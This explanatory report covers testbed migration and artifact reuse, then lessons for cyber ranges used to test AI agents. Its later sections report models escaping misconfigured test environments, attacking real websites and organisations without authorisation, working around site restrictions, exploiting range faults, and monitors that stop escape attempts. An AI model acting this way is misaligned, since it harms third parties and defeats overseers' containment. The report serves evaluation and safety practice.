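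GENI, a research network with equipment at many universities, shut down on 1 August 2023 after more than a decade. ExoGENI, which ran some of the sites, had already started to close because of its age. Its team said that the hardware was almost ten years old and that they could no longer maintain it with reasonable effort. GENI now directs users to FABRIC, a newer programmable network, and provides instructions for moving. FABRIC has different hardware, so researchers who measured speeds or delays on GENI need new baselines there.

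The move from DETERLab to SPHERE is the best documented example. According to USC Viterbi, DETERLab was modernised because its control software was close to 20 years old, its network switches were 15 years old, and it still used 360 old PCs. In February 2023 DETERLab began moving research projects to new machines and new control software called Merge. The modernised testbed later became the first part of SPHERE.

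Users could convert their old experiments with a single command, but the converter skipped the choice of operating system, the type of hardware and the startup commands. According to DeterLab's *Migration Instructions*, this was because the new platform had different operating-system images and could not yet run startup commands. A converted experiment could therefore have the right layout of machines and links but run different software on different hardware. Staff also limited the transfer of files to 10 gigabytes per user or project and told users to delete large files they no longer needed.

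Teachers had more to do if they had written their own exercises. DeterLab's *Migrating Your Materials* tells them to translate the network description with a script and write a new installation script for each machine that needs one. They also had to copy every file that the old startup commands used and correct its location in the new script. Staff had already updated DETERLab's shared exercises for everyone, so teachers who used those only had to delete the old copy and adopt the new one.

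### Difficulties that practice does not remove

Someone who revives an old experiment has to work out why it fails, often without the original author's help, and diagnosing failures is one of the tasks testbed users find hardest. Mirkovic and Pusey (2021), in *User Experiences on Network Testbeds*, interviewed 13 students and then surveyed 69 people who had used testbeds for research or classes. Practice made it easier to set up experiments and copy files, but not to design experiments, monitor them or diagnose failures, which about 25 to 30 percent of users continued to find difficult. Testbeds offered little help beyond showing whether a machine was working and reachable.

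About a quarter of those surveyed had trouble resuming work after a long break. Most testbeds did not save a machine's state when a user gave it back, which was a significant problem for almost all the students interviewed. Some wrote down their commands or made scripts to restore the machine, and others forced themselves to finish an assignment in one sitting. An experiment finished in one sitting may leave no such record for later researchers to follow.

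Almost half of the users surveyed said staff were helpful, and only 10 percent said they were slow to respond. Sixty percent enjoyed using testbeds, and 87 percent found them very or extremely helpful for their research or learning. But Mirkovic and Pusey estimate that they reached well under 1 percent of testbed users, and most of those had used DETERLab. They also did not survey people who had tried a testbed and given up, so the results probably understate the difficulties. The most common requests included better documentation, a library of sample experiments, clearer error messages and a way to save and restore an experiment's state.

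### Testing the materials at publication

Many conferences now ask reviewers to test the code and data behind papers, a process called artifact evaluation. According to Olszewski (2024), ACM WiSec was the first security conference to do this, in 2017. ACSAC followed the same year, USENIX Security in 2020 and NDSS in 2025.

SIGOPS's *Lessons from Five Years of Artifact Evaluation at EuroSys* describes the process at one systems conference. Authors submit their materials with instructions for reproducing the paper's main claims. Three or four reviewers first check that the basics work, then try to build the software and reproduce the claims. They can award separate badges for materials that are publicly available, that work as described, and that reproduce the main results. Authors can exchange anonymous messages with the reviewers and fix problems during the review. Later users do not have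 this help, and answers given in the messages may never be added to the written instructions.

Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tested how well such materials serve later users. They took 97 sets of materials from ACSAC and a privacy conference, PETS, some from 2020 and some from a more recent year. Reviewers had already used every set to reproduce key results. The researchers generally allowed an hour for each and did not contact the authors, but they could search the web and ask AI systems for help. Ballon (2026), in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, gives the numbers that remained at each stage:

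| Stage | Sets of materials remaining |
|---|---|
| Had the badge for reproduced results | 97 |
| Could be found and were complete | 85 |
| Needed only widely available hardware and software | 62 |
| Ran within an hour | 43 |
| Needed less than ten minutes of active effort | 23 |

The overall success rate was 44 percent, but this counts materials that needed special equipment as failures. Of the 62 sets that needed only ordinary equipment, 69 percent ran. A longer time limit would probably have raised that rate, as it did in the Collberg survey. But the researchers checked only whether the materials ran, not whether they still gave the published results.

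Three sets that had worked during the review were unusable four months later. Part of the problem is that authors package their work in many ways, and 38 percent of the sets used more than one packaging system. Each system adds software that can change after publication.

Stricter storage rules can stop materials from disappearing. According to IEEE S&P's *Badges* page, authors who want the "available" badge must put the final version of their materials in a permanent public archive with a fixed identifier. This preserves the files, but other software they need can still change. Rani (2026) adds that reviewers mainly check whether materials work and largely overlook whether they are secure. A researcher who installs old code may therefore bring its security weaknesses into a new project.

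Even preserved materials are of little use if nobody can find them. Mirkovic and Balenson list the catalogue SEARCCH (Sharing Expertise and Artifacts for Reuse through a Cybersecurity Community Hub) among their group's earlier projects. It evidently did not become the one place everybody looks. *ReproDB*, a 2026 project, found the results of artifact evaluation scattered across inconsistent conference websites, with no way to search security and systems materials together by topic. It has collected results from 13 conferences between 2017 and 2026 into one database.

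### Keeping experiments on a shared platform

SPHERE's developers want authors, reviewers and later users to work on the same testbed. They have built a reviewer portal and connected SPHERE to HotCRP, a system conferences use to manage reviews, so reviewers can get one set of machines for each paper. SPHERE supported artifact evaluation for NDSS 2025 and listed CCS 2025 and IEEE S&P 2026 as the next conferences. The team also offers to archive materials that pass evaluation, but somebody has to email the team when the materials are ready, which a busy author or reviewer could easily forget to do.

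SPHERE is packaging experiments that many people might reuse as "representative experimentation environments", which later researchers can run and extend. Each must fully reproduce at least one set of published results. Other researchers must also have used it in at least two publications, unless it shows strong potential for reuse. SPHERE pays students $5,000 a month for up to three months to move such an experiment to the testbed, so one environment can cost $15,000 in wages.

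SPHERE has the resources to package only a small part of the published experiments. In early 2026, Mirkovic and Balenson listed materials from security papers, a platform for studying internet censorship, reconstructed datasets and a simulation of the network inside a vehicle. These are useful starting points for new studies, but someone who wants to repeat an ordinary paper's experiment will rarely find it there.

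In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue that artifact evaluation has made materials better and more available but has not yet increased reuse. They propose that researchers keep updating each other's materials after publication, as open-source programmers do. The published version would stay unchanged, and each newer version would link back to it and credit its contributors.

Keeping both the original environment and an updated version would ease the conflict between exact and secure copies. A researcher could use the original to check a published result and the updated version for new work. If their results differed, running both on the same machines would help show whether the updates were responsible. But somebody has to do the updating, and most experiments may never attract a volunteer, judging by how briefly Emulab's users needed most of their own disk images. Ricci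 and colleagues' preference for preserving the original environment therefore remains more practical for work with few users, as long as suitable machines exist.

The four-year project to build SPHERE began its last year in October 2026. The packaged experiments stored there could outlast its present machines, because Merge can manage any facility that supports its interface. They would still depend on someone maintaining Merge, or on a converter that keeps the operating systems and startup commands that DETERLab's converter left out.

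## What the testbed record suggests for networks that test AI agents

Cyber ranges for AI agents face many of the problems that Emulab and DETERLab faced. An agent here is a language model that can run commands on a computer and act on the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, first gave agents public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented defenders watching for intruders. AISI therefore began building whole networks with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools.

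### The ranges in use

One of these networks, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The agent has to take data from a protected internal database, which requires 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones that show how far an unsuccessful attempt got. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses data from five independent attempts, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

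In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

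AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The range has separate groups of Windows machines for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks. The agent starts without a password for any of these groups and must gain administrative control of the research machines.

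AISI did not plant a route for the agent to find, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at median costs of $168 and $429.

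Academic researchers have also built ranges with several machines, such as MHBench, a collection of eight scenarios with 2 to 30 machines each. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI agents as attackers on MHBench, on practice networks from the company Hack The Box, and on two networks of about 15 and 20 machines from the supplier CYBER RANGES. The experimenters then added AI agents as defenders.

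| Range | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | weak | newer Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | strong settings and automated protection, but nobody responding | GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs |
| MHBench and two other platforms | none active | attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time |
| The same three platforms | AI defenders | attackers succeeded 0 to 55 percent of the time |

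Other laboratories can rent ranges of this kind. SpecterOps advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios for its *Cyber Ranges for AI*, which can run several copies at once. A group that wanted to repeat the Zero Energy test would need to match the original network's configuration closely, because small differences can decide whether an attack works.

### Checking the build before the agent starts

Zero Energy had a difference of this kind. A router misconfiguration let the agent reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines at the network's edge. This fault, for which Zorz quotes AISI's description, gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. More runs on the same network could not have averaged this out, because each would have had the same advantage.

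If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same router, it failed despite the same advantage, so the newer models are still clearly better at this task. But the mistake makes the result weaker evidence that either newer model could have broken in from the intended starting position. AISI could correct the router and rerun the models to find out whether they can, and compare the results to see how much the extra access helped.

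The faults that troubled Emulab's users were often failed connections. A cyber range also needs to test that its network blocks the connections it should. Before each run, a program on the agent's machine could try every service that should be unreachable under the design and save the replies. The program would have to work from the written design rather than the router's settings, for the same reason that Emulab's developers kept Linktest's code separate from the rest of the testbed.

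A simple connection test might still have missed the Zero Energy fault, because the agent had to send unusual traffic to exploit it. Evaluators can ask an AI model to look for such faults. In a two-week exercise, AISI had several models search a test copy of its own research platform. They found several real problems, including a previously unknown mistake in the cloud settings that let malicious users impersonate others. This shows that models can find faults that operators have missed, although AISI tested a research platform rather than a range.

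Configuration mistakes have affected other AI tests too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A testing partner had misconfigured its environment, which let the models reach the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. Anthropic then searched records of its own recent evaluations and found various configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the test.

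During a freeze of about a month in spring 2026, Anthropic also examined the environments in which it trains models and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems that included broken tasks, wrong settings and opportunities to cheat. Automated monitors had caught some faulty environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. The rate may differ for cyber ranges, which are usually larger and fewer. Still, these findings suggest that designers should expect mistakes and make sure someone investigates the warnings.

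Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model under test look for ways out of the closed environment, with people watching closely and ideally inside a second closed environment. A stronger model makes this check stronger, so a later model may find a fault that an earlier one missed. Evaluators would then have to determine whether the fault had affected their older results.

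Partners should also confirm that the task can be solved. If the target machine is switched off, a capable model will fail, and the failure may be mistaken for a lack of ability. Anthropic adds that agents often respond to an impossible task by looking for another way to complete it, which makes them more likely to act outside the test. A broken network link on Emulab could only spoil the measurements, but on a cyber range that tests AI agents it may also cause a safety incident.

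The incidents and the router fault show that wrong settings occur in AI tests and can change what happens. We can only infer that a routine check would have caught them, but it probably would have in Anthropic's case, since an open internet connection is easy to detect.

### Removing what the last run left behind

An intrusion detector that kept its count between runs spoiled the first comparison between Sandia and Texas A&M. An agent that breaks into a network can leave much more behind, such as changed passwords, copied files, running programs or accounts locked by alarms it triggered. The next agent might find a way in already open, or an account locked that should have been usable, and its score would then depend partly on what the previous agent did.

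The safest method is to delete the whole network after each run and rebuild it from its description. Restoring saved copies of the machines is faster, but any fault in the saved state then affects every run. With either method, a short script can catch a failed reset before the agent starts by comparing the accounts, running programs, open connections and changed files with a reference list.

Some of the state is outside the network. Long runs can exceed the amount of text a model can consider at once, so the tests on The Last Ones used "context compaction", which shortens the agent's history as it works. If an agent saves notes or summaries where later runs can read them, those runs are no longer independent. The same is true if an agent can change the contents of a shared store of downloaded software.

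At GPT-6 Astra's median time, 11 consecutive runs would take about 19 days. Evaluators can save time by running several copies of the range at once, but the copies may compete for the same physical machines, as Emulab's virtual nodes did. A run that shares a busy computer does not start under the same conditions as one that has the computer to itself.

The evidence for this lesson comes from ordinary testbeds, so applying it to AI ranges is an inference. The inference seems safe because the agent's task is to change the state of other people's machines.

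### Recording the agent as well as the network

In the terms Ricci and colleagues use for repeatable experiments, the system under test includes the exact version of the model, its instructions, the program that connects it to its tools, the tools themselves, the token budget and the rule for ending a run. According to Zorz, AISI noted that better supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results on Zero Energy. Anyone who repeats the test with a different budget is therefore testing a different system.

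Results on The Last Ones show why exact version numbers are needed. Claude Mythos Preview's score rose from 3 to 6 out of 10 between two versions with the same public name. Press accounts also disagree about OpenAI's GPT-5.5. gentic.news reports that it solved the range in 2 of 10 attempts, but *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives 3 of 10. They may describe different sets of attempts, or one may be wrong. Readers could tell which if the date, model version and settings of each attempt were listed.

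The wording of an agent's instructions can matter as much as any technical setting. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access when it was actually connected. In one case, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website. Anthropic thinks these conditions contributed to the models' behaviour. It now advises evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements about the environment, which may be false.

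AI tests have one advantage over older experiments, because the software can save every command an agent gives and every reply it receives. This record is usually too long to read in full. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide which parts to examine, and check their interpretation against the original record.

A saved record could also help evaluators measure the effect of a fault. Suppose they correct the Zero Energy router and replay the commands from a successful run. If the commands stop working at the point where the agent used the extra access, that run depended on the fault. The agent might still have found another way into the corrected network, so evaluators would need new runs to learn whether it would have failed there.

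They also need a rule for runs that end early. GPT-6 Astra's result is 11 out of 11 if the interrupted run is left out and 11 out of 12 if it counts as a failure. Leaving it out is fair if the interruption had nothing to do with the agent, as EconoTimes reports. But longer runs are more likely to hit an infrastructure problem, and the longest runs may be the ones going badly, so excluding interrupted runs could inflate the success rate. Evaluators can avoid this bias by deciding in advance which interruptions to exclude and by reporting every interruption.

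### Twenty runs on one build or four on each of five

Evaluators planning 20 runs must decide how many times to build the network. In this example, which uses invented figures, each run receives a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of milestones reached. The average score varies between builds with a standard deviation of 0.2, perhaps because a service starts slightly differently or a machine gets less memory. Scores for runs on the same build vary with a standard deviation of 0.4.

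The standard error measures how far the average score is likely to be from the true average over all possible builds. With B builds and R runs on each, it is

√(0.2²/B + 0.4²/(B × R)).

The first term shrinks only when the number of builds increases. The second shrinks with the total number of runs.

| Builds | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.13 |
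| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 |

Five builds with four runs each are much more informative than 20 runs on one build, and better even than 1,000, because no number of runs on one build can show whether it is typical. Twenty builds with one run each give the smallest error, but evaluators could not separate the differences between builds from the differences between runs. Five builds with four runs each allow a rough estimate of both, and a few more builds would make the estimate of differences between builds more reliable.

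Evaluators who used a single build would probably not notice the problem, because they would see only the variation between runs. They would calculate a standard error of 0.4/√20, or about 0.09, which is less than half the real figure.

Measurements on Emulab and CloudLab show that builds and servers differ in speed. The measurements don't show whether an agent can break into some more easily than others, and this may vary from range to range. If the builds turn out to be practically identical, the evaluators have lost only the time spent constructing them, which is small if the process is automatic.

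Extra builds won't reveal a mistake in the file that defines a range. If that file contains a faulty router setting, all five builds will have it and their results will agree closely. Only a check against the intended design, or a comparison with a network someone else built, can reveal the mistake.

The number of runs still matters when scores are close. If the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 about 37 percent of the time. The newer version may well be better, but these attempts are weak evidence of it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs of Zero Energy are a much clearer result. If its chance of success in each run were below about 74 percent, it would succeed in all 12 less than 2.5 percent of the time. This calculation treats the runs as independent and applies only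 to AISI's configuration of Zero Energy.

### Trying a second platform

The company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on its own set of tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. This seems at first to conflict with AISI's results, in which the same model solved Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, in every completed run.

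The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no standard meaning. Irregular's targets may have had protections that Zero Energy lacked, and the router fault may have made Zero Energy easier. To find out, one of the two organisations would have to run its tests on the other's targets, as Texas A&M did with Sandia's experiment. Until then, readers should check which protections "hardened" refers to in each test.

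The measured improvement between models also depends on the platform. On Irregular's short network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 percent and GPT-6 Astra 100 percent. These tasks were almost too easy for both models, which left no room for a large difference. On Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. In Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, the two scored 51 and 52 percent.

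Ricci and colleagues wanted testbeds to offer varied hardware. Ranges for testing AI agents should probably vary instead in their software, their layout and who builds them. If SpecterOps builds ranges for several evaluators, its habits could affect all their results, even when the evaluators work independently.

Defenders also affect results, and their effect is much larger than the differences testbed researchers found between most machines. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the best defending agents on MHBench stopped the attackers from reaching any of their goals, in some cases for as little as $1.31 per session. On one CYBER RANGES network, a defender running Opus 4.6 kept all 15 machines safe. On another, it reduced the number of captured machines by 45 percent and tripled the time the attackers needed. A score measured without defenders is therefore a poor guide to how the same attack would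 do on a network with good ones.

### Matching the network to the claim

Edwards and colleagues recommend drawing a boundary around the system under test. That boundary is harder to place with an AI agent, because the agent may use any part of the network. Evaluators can start from the claim they want to make and ask which features of the network could affect whether it holds.

| Claim | What the range must represent well | How far Zero Energy supports it |
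|---|---|---|
| The newer models are better than the older one at this kind of attack | the same network for each model | strongly |
| A model can find its own way through a well-configured company network | the software, access rules and protections | well, apart from the router fault and one missing Windows protection |
| It can do this without being stopped | defenders who investigate and respond | weakly |
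| It can break into most companies | cloud services, users and old systems | weakly |

The missing Windows protection is a good example of testbed distortion. AISI turned off a feature that isolates sensitive parts of Windows, including stored credentials, because it did not work well with "nested virtualisation" (running virtual machines inside other virtual machines). The platform's limits therefore removed a defence that a real company might have. In the terms of the earlier emulation studies, this is a loss of functional fidelity, which is likely to matter more than a slow link for most AI ranges.

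The Zero Energy range had automated protection but no security team or AI system to respond to alarms. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, which might give a real security team time to notice and react, but the range can't show whether it would. The range also lacked real users, the old systems that accumulate in most companies, and a cloud identity service, which AISI acknowledged most organisations now rely on. These omissions may not all make the test easier than attacking a real network, since careless users and forgotten machines often help an attacker.

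The fidelity an evaluator needs also depends on the rule the result will inform. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second criterion because the agents received an objective and had to work out the rest. A single artificial network cannot show that a model meets the first, which concerns many real systems.

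A range also becomes easier with age. The Windows machines in Zero Energy had updates from before September 2026. Keeping that version lets evaluators compare later models fairly, but researchers will continue to publish flaws that newer updates fix. A model released in 2028 might solve the old range using public information, whereas the Astra models had to do original research. Evaluators could keep the original network as a fixed reference and build an updated copy for claims about current security. The expectation that Zero Energy will become easier is based on what happened to old disk images on testbeds and has yet to be shown for Zero Energy itself.

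### Where AI agents differ from older experiments

When Sandia and Texas A&M scanned the same devices in the same order, they expected the same count at every second. An AI agent may choose different actions each time, so two correct runs can have almost nothing in common. Evaluators can repeat the conditions, but they should expect to reproduce only how often the agent succeeds, how long it takes and which kinds of behaviour occur.

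Some unsafe behaviour is rare, so a number of runs that is large enough to measure an agent's success can be far too small to show that the agent is safe. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity challenge that agents using several models attempted 122 times. In 10 of these runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet without authorisation. If every run had the same chance of this, about 8 percent, an evaluator would have a 65 percent chance of seeing no such behaviour in five runs and a 36 percent chance of seeing none in 12.

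Much of the testbed research on timing matters less for networks that test AI agents. An error of a few milliseconds is unlikely to change whether an agent succeeds after 15 hours, and even the 13-second freezes in Sandia's virtual machines would usually be harmless. But a slow reply can make an agent conclude that a service is off, an overloaded range can use up the time limit, and some attacks and alarms depend on precise timing. No experiment has yet settled how much such delays affect success counts, so it is sensible to record how busy the range's computers were and check whether heavy load is linked to failed runs.

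Quirks of the network may matter much more when testing AI agents. In the Lincoln Laboratory recordings, some detectors happened to learn header values that gave attacks away. An agent can search for such clues. It might recognise a range from its machine names, lack of users or unusually neat files. It might also exploit a mistake in the range to reach its goal, and an unintended connection that an ordinary program would never use can become its main route.

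Recognising a test could also change how an agent behaves. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic examined this by editing the record of one incident to include stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking, although it recognised that real harm had become more likely, so the belief that nothing was real does not fully explain its behaviour in that case. The experiment used edited versions of a single record, and it doesn't show how other models would react or whether an agent would be more careful if it were certain the targets were real.

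Testbed researchers want authors to publish everything so that others can repeat their work. But this poses another problem for tests of AI agents, one that doesn't arise with routers or file systems. If evaluators publish a range and its solution, the text may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well by remembering the answer.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws, are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 percent on the original version and 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have seen the older flaws in training. The newer flaws may also have been harder, and the model scored only 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, a different test that noze describes as the hardest of the three. Researchers could separate the two explanations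 by testing the model on old and new flaws that experts consider equally difficult.

Keeping a range secret protects it from leaking but stops outsiders from finding mistakes in it. Evaluators can lend the complete range to a second group that agrees not to publish it, as Sandia shared its files with Texas A&M. They can publish the number of runs, the checks, the settings and the known faults immediately, and release the network once they no longer need it for testing. Nobody has shown that this arrangement prevents leakage, but it would let at least one other group repeat the result.

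### Keeping agents inside the test

DETERLab's operators put several barriers between malware and the internet. Before July 2026, Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. When a partner got the configuration wrong, nothing else stopped the models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later identified four models that had reached the open internet, all in evaluations from the same partner. One of the models attacked a real company's website in four runs. AI tests therefore provide direct evidence for using several independent layers, in addition to the older practice at DETERLab.

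The incident AISI reported in August had a different cause. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run and a new look at evaluation design.

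On 9 October Anthropic published another report, on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and everyday internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes how Claude submitted real forms on live websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies, and worked around restrictions there. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

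An instruction in an agent's prompt is an experiment constraint, in the terms Wroclawski and colleagues used for DETERLab. Claude often worked around restrictions instead of stopping, so evaluators also need testbed constraints, which are enforced from outside the agent. The instruction is still useful because it makes clear which actions count as violations.

In October, US agencies led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency also published voluntary guidance on closed test environments. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed on the subject.

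Cutting a range off from the internet makes runs easier to repeat, because websites and downloads can't change between them. It also removes resources that a real attacker would have, so a low score may understate what the agent could do outside the range. Evaluators can copy useful manuals and software into the range beforehand, as testbed users had to do for old experiments. This gives every run the same materials, but evaluators have to guess what an agent might need.

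Language models can also imitate the whole environment, including each computer's replies. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), no command reached a real system, so the test could not harm anyone. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This method is useful for studying what an agent will attempt, but it is a poor way to find out whether an attack would work, because the imitation may accept a command that a real computer would reject.

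Safety measures can affect a model's test score. Anthropic's new monitoring program blocks an attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. If evaluators count the stopped run as a failure, a model that often tries to escape will seem less capable than it is. If they leave the run out, the published results will omit the behaviour that caused the alert. Evaluators can avoid both problems by reporting successes, failures and stopped runs separately and saving the record of each stopped run for someone to examine.
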